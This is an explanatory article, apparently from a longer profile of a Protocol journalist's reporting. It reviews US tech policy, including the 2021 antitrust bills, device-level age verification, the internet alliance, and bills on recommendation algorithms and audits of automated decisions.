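Lapowsky's surviving work includes much less on antitrust. In June 2021, the week a House committee debated the most ambitious competition bills in years, Platformer's *The Big Tech antitrust bills get their hearing* recommended her story about shareholder activism. Activists had proposed changes at Facebook, Google and Amazon and lost every vote, but a recent win at the oil company Exxon had encouraged them. The subject is related because shareholders might also set rules for a company when Congress doesn't.

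The bills came out of a House investigation that had produced a 449-page report. David Cicilline, a Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Republican, announced five of them on June 11, according to ITIF's *The House's Antitrust Legislative Package* (2021), and the Judiciary Committee approved those and a sixth at a session on June 23 and 24. The Congressional Research Service's *The Big Tech Antitrust Bills* (2021) called the package "the most comprehensive effort to date" on digital competition. The six bills would have made these changes:

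- The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. Amazon, for example, couldn't have used outside sellers' data to develop competing goods.
- The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have let the government sue to break up the platforms. Facebook might have had to give up Instagram and WhatsApp.
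- A bill on acquisitions would have barred the platforms from most purchases of competitors.
- A bill on switching would have made it easier for people to take their data to another service.
- A bill on merger fees would have raised more money for the FTC and the Justice Department.
- A bill on state lawsuits would have let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they had chosen.

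Every bill had a Republican co-sponsor, but the Republican leadership wanted something else. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, complained about the platforms' "censorship" of conservatives. More competition might eventually give conservatives other places to post, but it wouldn't stop Facebook from removing posts. Some moderate Democrats, including two Californians on the committee, worried about the bills' effect on investment and jobs.

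Advocacy groups, most of which received money from the platforms, warned that Cicilline's bill would stop Google from showing YouTube videos in search results and Apple from preinstalling its app for finding a lost phone. These groups had an interest in making the bill sound as disruptive as possible, but Platformer, which supported parts of the package, also complained that Congress had said little about what would happen to specific products. Buck called the bills "a scalpel, not a chainsaw", though Platformer thought they looked more like a chainsaw.

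The two least disruptive bills, on merger fees and state lawsuits, became law in the budget Congress passed at the end of 2022, as Klobuchar recounted at a Senate hearing the following year. A Senate committee approved a version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, but the full Senate didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

### Asking for a user's age at setup

In fall 2021, while Congress was discussing the leaked Facebook research on Instagram and teenagers, Lapowsky wrote about a proposal from Alex Stamos. He had been Facebook's head of security and was now director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research center. Apps usually ask for a date of birth when someone signs up, and a child can simply enter a false one. Stamos wanted the law to move the question to the phone. 9to5Mac quoted the plan from her story:

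1. When someone first sets up a phone or tablet sold in the United States, the device asks whether its main user is a child.
2. The device stores the child's date of birth locally, so the date itself doesn't have to go to each app company.
3. It calculates the child's age in whole years and makes that number available to every app through an API.
4. App stores use the age to filter out apps that the child is too young for.
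5. Apps that do accept children adjust their features by age, because a 6-year-old and a 16-year-old need different protections.

AppleInsider's *Ex-Facebook security chief says Apple should do more to protect children* traced the proposal to a September 28 Twitter thread. Another suggestion in the thread was to make developers publish child safety plans for different age groups.

Lapowsky compared the idea with Apple's and Android's existing parental controls, which let parents block apps or limit the time spent on them. Those settings were off by default. She wrote that access was "either on or off, with no in-between," and the controls didn't change what happened inside an app once a child opened it.

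The plan depends on an adult being there for the setup. A parent who buys a child's first phone could enter the right age once, and the child would then have to get around that setting on the device instead of lying about their age in each new app. The plan works less well for a tablet that a family shares or an old phone that a teenager sets up alone.

It also raises a privacy problem. New America's *App Stores vs. Platforms* argued that age verification mandates put the privacy and safety of everyone, including adults, at risk. Stamos' version would reveal much less than uploading an identity document, but it would still tell every app that a user was a child, including apps whose makers had bad intentions. Rounding the age helps only partly, because an app that checked regularly would see it change from 12 to 13 and could work out the child's birthday.

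Companies have since fought over who should check users' ages. Meta, X and Snap praised a South Dakota bill that would have given the job to app stores, which Apple and Google run. Apple wanted platforms to verify their own users. Each company wanted someone else to take on the cost and legal risk. But Apple added something close to Stamos' first step in 2025, when an iPhone software update began asking for the main user's age range during setup, 9to5Mac reported. Apple uses the answer to set up parental controls and safety features.

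California went further in October 2025 with the Digital Age Assurance Act. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Promise and Limits of Device-Level Age Attestation*, the act requires users to give their age when they activate a device, and a parent answers for anyone under 18. As enacted, the law takes effect in January 2027, so its effects are still unknown at the end of 2026. Other states have required websites to check ages themselves. The Supreme Court upheld that approach for pornographic sites in 2025, but a rule covering every phone and every kind of app raises different questions about speech.

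### The Alliance for the Future of the Internet

The Biden administration tried to write rules for other governments as well as for companies. In *What is the Alliance for the Future of the Internet?*, Lapowsky (2021) reported on December 6 that the White House was days away from announcing a coalition of democracies committed to an open internet. Digital rights advocates, foreign governments and even other American officials had spent a month pushing the White House to rethink the plan, and the details were still changing.

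The White House had intended to launch the alliance at its Summit for Democracy that week, but postponed it. Brookings' *How Biden can make his internet freedom agenda a success* supported her report, attributing the delay to the same kinds of critics, including some inside the US government. They worried that the alliance might take resources away from existing groups like the Freedom Online Coalition, in which more than 30 governments already worked on these issues. They were also worried by a leaked timeline that had a few governments drafting proposals before anyone consulted civil society.

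The most serious objection was to membership. The leaked plan offered the benefits of an open internet to countries that accepted its principles, while "declining those benefits to non-adherent nations". This might put pressure on a repressive government, but it could also cut off the dissidents who most needed the open internet. Brookings warned that the plan would help split the internet into national systems, which the alliance was supposed to prevent. Its *The US must broaden its internet strategy beyond China* added that many advocates suspected the project was mainly about countering Chinese influence.

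In April 2022 the United States and about 60 partners instead issued a Declaration for the Future of the Internet. Because it was a nonbinding statement of principles, it avoided the problem of excluding countries from an internet club. Some of the geopolitical purpose remained. According to Brookings' *Battle lines for the future of the internet*, the declaration criticized authoritarian governments and efforts to "splinter the global Internet", and a US national security official chaired the launch meeting. The declaration also criticized concentrated market power and the amount of personal data companies collect, problems that Congress was failing to address at home.

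### Modernizing public services

A week after Lapowsky's story on the alliance, Biden signed an executive order directing 17 federal agencies to make public services easier to use. A president can do this without Congress, so it was simpler than regulating Facebook. The order's commitments included online passport renewal and better digital tools for retirement benefits and Medicare.

Protocol published a follow-up in January 2022. The Benton Institute lists it without a byline, under a headline that includes the words "Getting it done won't be easy". The State Department opened online passport renewal to the general public in September 2024, almost three years after the promise, but only for routine renewals by adults who met certain conditions.

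## Bills on algorithms and automated decisions

While Protocol was publishing, Congress considered two main ways to regulate algorithms. One bill would have made it easier to sue platforms over what they recommended to people, and another would have made companies test the software they use to decide things like who gets a mortgage. No source confirms that Lapowsky wrote a story about either bill, and a colleague wrote Protocol's best-documented story on the second.

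### Who wrote Protocol's stories on algorithms

That colleague was Kate Kaye. Her byline on *This Senate Bill Would Force Companies To Audit AI Used for Housing* (Kaye, 2022) survives because BSA, a software trade group she quoted, reposted the article's opening.

It is less clear who wrote the November 2021 story about Facebook telling employees to avoid the words "discrimination" and "bias", because the Benton Institute listed the headline without a byline. It is also unclear whether the story drew on the documents Frances Haugen had leaked, which were then the source of dozens of news stories. *Facebook Doc Stories* (Harbath, 2021), a running list of that coverage by former Facebook public policy director Katie Harbath, doesn't include it. But Harbath warned that she was having trouble keeping the list up to date, so the omission is only weak evidence that the story had another source.

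The headline alone doesn't show what kinds of communication Facebook's guidance covered or how the company explained it. Facebook may have had an ordinary legal reason for the guidance. "Discrimination" has a specific meaning in housing, lending and employment law, and an employee's loose use of the word could become evidence in a lawsuit. But advice like this could also discourage employees from describing a real problem clearly.

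Harbath listed five Protocol stories based on the leaked documents, published between October 25 and November 3. Their subjects included climate change denial on Facebook, engineers who turned down its job offers, and people who had left its integrity team, which worked on problems like misinformation. Harbath didn't include bylines, but Lapowsky may have written some of the stories, since they are close to what she usually covers.

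### Suing over recommendations

Haugen's leak gave House Democrats an opening to act on personalized algorithms. On October 14, 2021, nine days after her Senate testimony, they announced the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act. Its sponsor, Frank Pallone, chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, which had jurisdiction over the issue. According to Axios' *Congress vs. "the algorithm"* (2021), his position gave the bill more momentum than some earlier attempts to change platforms' legal protections.

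The Washington Times (2021) reported that Pallone called designing algorithms that promote extremism and disinformation "a conscious choice". This is the best argument for the bill, because a platform decides to show a harmful post to a particular person even when someone else wrote it. Pallone wanted platforms to be answerable for that decision.

News reports said that the bill would apply to platforms that "knowingly or recklessly" made harmful recommendations. The *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021*, as Pallone introduced it, was broader. A platform would have lost its Section 230 protection for a user's post if all of these were true:

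- The platform "knew or should have known" that it was making a personalized recommendation, or it made one recklessly.
- The recommendation "materially contributed to a physical or severe emotional injury to any person".
- The platform had more than 5 million monthly visitors or users in at least ten of the previous 12 months.
- The recommendation wasn't a direct response to something the user had searched for.

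The first condition would rarely have protected a platform. It was met if the platform knew it was making a personalized recommendation, even if it didn't know the post was dangerous, and every company with a personalized feed knows that it has one. Platforms would have had to rely mostly on the limit on injuries for protection.

The bill also exempted web hosting, domain registration, data storage and similar infrastructure, so it avoided the problem with web hosts that Lapowsky had raised with Mark Warner about his own bill.

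Suppose a teenager watches a few dieting videos, a video site starts recommending more extreme ones, and she becomes seriously ill. Section 230 would normally let the site ask a court to dismiss her family's lawsuit at the start. Under Pallone's bill, the lawsuit could continue, but the family would still have to show that the site had broken some other law or been negligent. The site could also argue that the First Amendment protected its recommendations. If the girl had searched for the extreme videos herself, the site would still be protected for the search results, but not for whatever it suggested next.

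The law professor Eugene Volokh also used video recommendations as an example when he testified to a House subcommittee. He said the bill would "sharply limit" platforms' immunity for personalized recommendations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *§ 230 and the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act*.

Critics opposed the bill on the day it was announced. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Axios that it was "well-intentioned, but it's a total mess". The law professor Eric Goldman called it "poorly drafted" in *There Is No Bottom When It Comes to Section 230 Reform Proposals* and suspected that it was mostly about messaging. He was surprised that senior Democrats, including his own representative, Anna Eshoo, had backed it.

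The main problem was the definition of a personalized algorithm, which covered any algorithm that "relies on information specific to an individual". Almost every feed relies on such information. A feed of only friends' posts uses a list of the user's friends, and a page of local events uses the user's location. The bill also required the algorithm to make an item materially more prominent than others, so it might not have covered a plain chronological feed. But it didn't explicitly exempt chronological feeds, and a cautious company wouldn't have wanted to test the question in court.

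The Internet Association's *Statement On Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act* took this objection too far. The group, which represented large internet companies, pointed out that algorithms are necessary for sending email and shopping online, but few of those uses would seriously injure anyone, and delivering an email isn't a recommendation. It argued more convincingly that platforms also use algorithms to limit the spread of harmful posts, and may do less of this if ranking creates legal risk.

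Platforms could also have responded by avoiding whole subjects. A company can't easily tell whether a post about eating disorders will help or hurt a particular reader, so the safest choice might be to recommend no posts on the subject, including those from support groups. Switching off personalization altogether would be expensive. One headline on Harbath's list, from the newsletter Big Technology, was about an experiment in which Facebook removed the News Feed algorithm and then gave up.

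The bill never got a floor vote and expired when that Congress ended, though Digital Policy Alert's *Content liability for harmful content included in Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act* lists it as "rejected" on January 3, 2023.

Courts have since considered the same question without a new law. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against TikTok over the death of a 10-year-old girl. The app had recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her, and the court treated that recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. In 2025 another appeals court sided with Facebook in a dispute over its algorithm, so a platform's liability may depend on where someone sues it.

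Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the Algorithm Accountability Act, in November 2025. It would require social media platforms to take reasonable care in designing, testing and running their algorithms. The *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025) from Kelly's office compares this duty to a manufacturer's responsibility for a product whose design foreseeably causes harm.

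Curtis and Kelly's bill would cover only bodily injury and death, not emotional injury. It would let victims sue for damages in federal court, whereas Pallone's bill would have removed a defense without creating a new right to sue. According to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, the newer bill explicitly exempts chronological feeds, which addresses part of the objection to Pallone's definition. But its threshold of 1 million registered users means it would reach smaller companies. congress.wiki's page *Algorithm Accountability Act* lists no progress since the day Curtis introduced the bill.

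### Testing software that makes decisions

The bill in Kaye's story, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, has a confusingly similar name but little to do with social media feeds. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced it in February 2022. It covered automated decision systems used in lending, employment and housing. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) also listed education, health care, utilities, legal services and adoption among the areas the bill covered.

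The sponsors argued that these systems can harm people without anyone noticing. Discrimination in lending was already illegal, but a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the software treats other people like her the same way. The lender may not know either if it has never checked. The bill would have required companies to check by conducting impact assessments. *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), from Representative Clarke's office, presented the bill as groundwork for future oversight by lawmakers and agencies.

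The sponsors cited an investigation by the news organization The Markup into racial disparities in mortgage denials. The Markup's *Markup Mortgage Industry Investigation Cited in Support of Algorithmic Accountability Bill* (2022) quoted their summary, which described software that had "inexplicably denied loans" to people whom lenders had only recently approved. Lenders' trade groups had objected that The Markup's analysis didn't include credit scores, which weren't in the public data. The objection is reasonable, but it also supports the bill, because a lender has its applicants' credit scores and could run the analysis that outsiders can't.

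### What a lender would have had to do

Take a mortgage company that earns $80 million a year and uses software to score applicants. It isn't a bank, which matters because the FTC would have enforced the law and generally has no authority over banks. The bill left the detailed rules to the FTC, but its text set out most of the work:

1. **Describe the old process.** If loan officers used to make these decisions, the company would record how they did it and what was wrong with it. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the software was an improvement.
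2. **Test the software's performance.** The company would define success, such as correctly predicting who will repay, and check whether the software did as well with real applicants as it had in tests.
3. **Compare groups.** It would look for differences in performance by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability.
4. **Document the data.** It would record where its data came from, why it chose that data and what alternatives it had considered.
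5. **Review applicants' options.** It would assess whether people knew that software was involved, could find out which factors had counted against them, and could correct a mistake or appeal.
6. **Try to fix serious harms.** If the tests showed a likely significant harm to applicants, the company would have to try to remove or reduce it.
7. **Report to the FTC.** It would send a summary before it started using a new system and another every year afterward. It would keep the full assessment itself.

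The third step is the hardest. If the software approves 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants, that difference alone doesn't prove the software is unfair, because the two groups' finances may differ. The company would need to compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit histories. Even then, it would know whether the people it approved had repaid their loans, but not how many of the people it rejected would have.

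A mortgage company would at least have had the necessary data, because federal law requires it to ask applicants about their race. The law generally forbids lenders to ask about race for most other consumer loans, so a car lender would have had to estimate it from things like names and addresses, making its results less reliable.

The FTC would have used the companies' summaries to build a public repository. A loan applicant could have looked up whether her lender used software to make decisions, what types of data the software relied on and how to contest a result. The repository would not have contained the full assessments. According to KQEN News Radio's *Wyden, Colleagues Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*, the bill would also have given the FTC 75 more staff to enforce the law.

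The bill would have required companies to assess their own AI, though the headline on Kaye's story said it would force them to "audit" it, which might suggest an independent auditor. The bill also didn't specify how large a disparity was acceptable, so a lender could have reported a large one, explained what it had tried, and continued to use the software unless another law prohibited it. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, described the aim as "a baseline of transparency and accountability", in an extract from the story in EPIC's *This Senate bill would force companies to audit AI used for housing* (2022).

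That baseline could still have mattered, because a company that had documented a disparity and ignored it would have struggled to claim later that it didn't know about it. The FTC could have acted against companies that didn't do the assessments, and state attorneys general could have sued on behalf of their residents. These risks would also have given companies a reason to write their assessments as cautiously as possible, much as a company might tell its employees to avoid the word "discrimination".

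BSA, the software trade group, told Kaye that it wanted the law to target "high risk systems" clearly and to divide responsibilities sensibly between the companies that develop software and those that use it. BSA represents developers, so it had an interest in how Congress divided those responsibilities, but dividing them is a real problem. For example, a mortgage company often buys its scoring software. Neither company can do a good assessment alone, because the developer knows how it built the software, while the lender knows who applied and what happened to them.

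### The 2019 and 2022 versions

Wyden, Booker and Clarke first introduced the bill in April 2019. That version would have required large companies to test their algorithms and fix any that were "inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory", according to Engadget's *Algorithmic Accountability Act*. It also covered how companies protected personal data. The 2022 version focused more closely on decisions and required companies to disclose much more.

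| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies had to assess | "High-risk" automated decision systems, and information systems that put personal data at high risk | Automated systems used for "critical decisions", such as loans, jobs and housing |
| Which companies | Those with over $50 million in annual receipts or data on over 1 million people or devices, plus data brokers | Those that used such systems and had over $50 million in receipts, over $250 million in equity value, or data on over 1 million people |
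| Software developers | No separate rule | A lower threshold of $5 million in receipts for those supplying the covered companies |
| Reports to the FTC | None required | A summary before use and every year |
| Public information | Only if the company chose to publish its assessment | A repository run by the FTC |

The sponsors of the 2022 bill had already replaced the phrase "high-risk" with a list of critical decisions when BSA asked for a law that targeted high-risk systems. The list was easier to apply. A company can tell whether its software helps decide who gets a mortgage, but under the 2019 bill it might have had to do much of an assessment just to find out whether the software was risky enough to need one.

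The 2019 version never made it out of committee, according to Engadget's *Democratic lawmakers take another stab at AI bias legislation*, and the 2022 version expired with that Congress. But their approach spread to other legislation, including a Senate privacy bill described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Federal Privacy Bill Would Require Audits of Algorithmic Decision-Making*.

The sponsors tried again in 2023, when Congress had become much more interested in AI. Courthouse News' *Senate Dems eye new AI transparency regs* reported Wyden's argument that companies needed to keep testing AI to make sure it "actually works". This goes beyond preventing discrimination, because software that rejects applicants at random would treat every group equally and still not work. Wyden and Clarke reintroduced the bill in 2025, and it has not become law.
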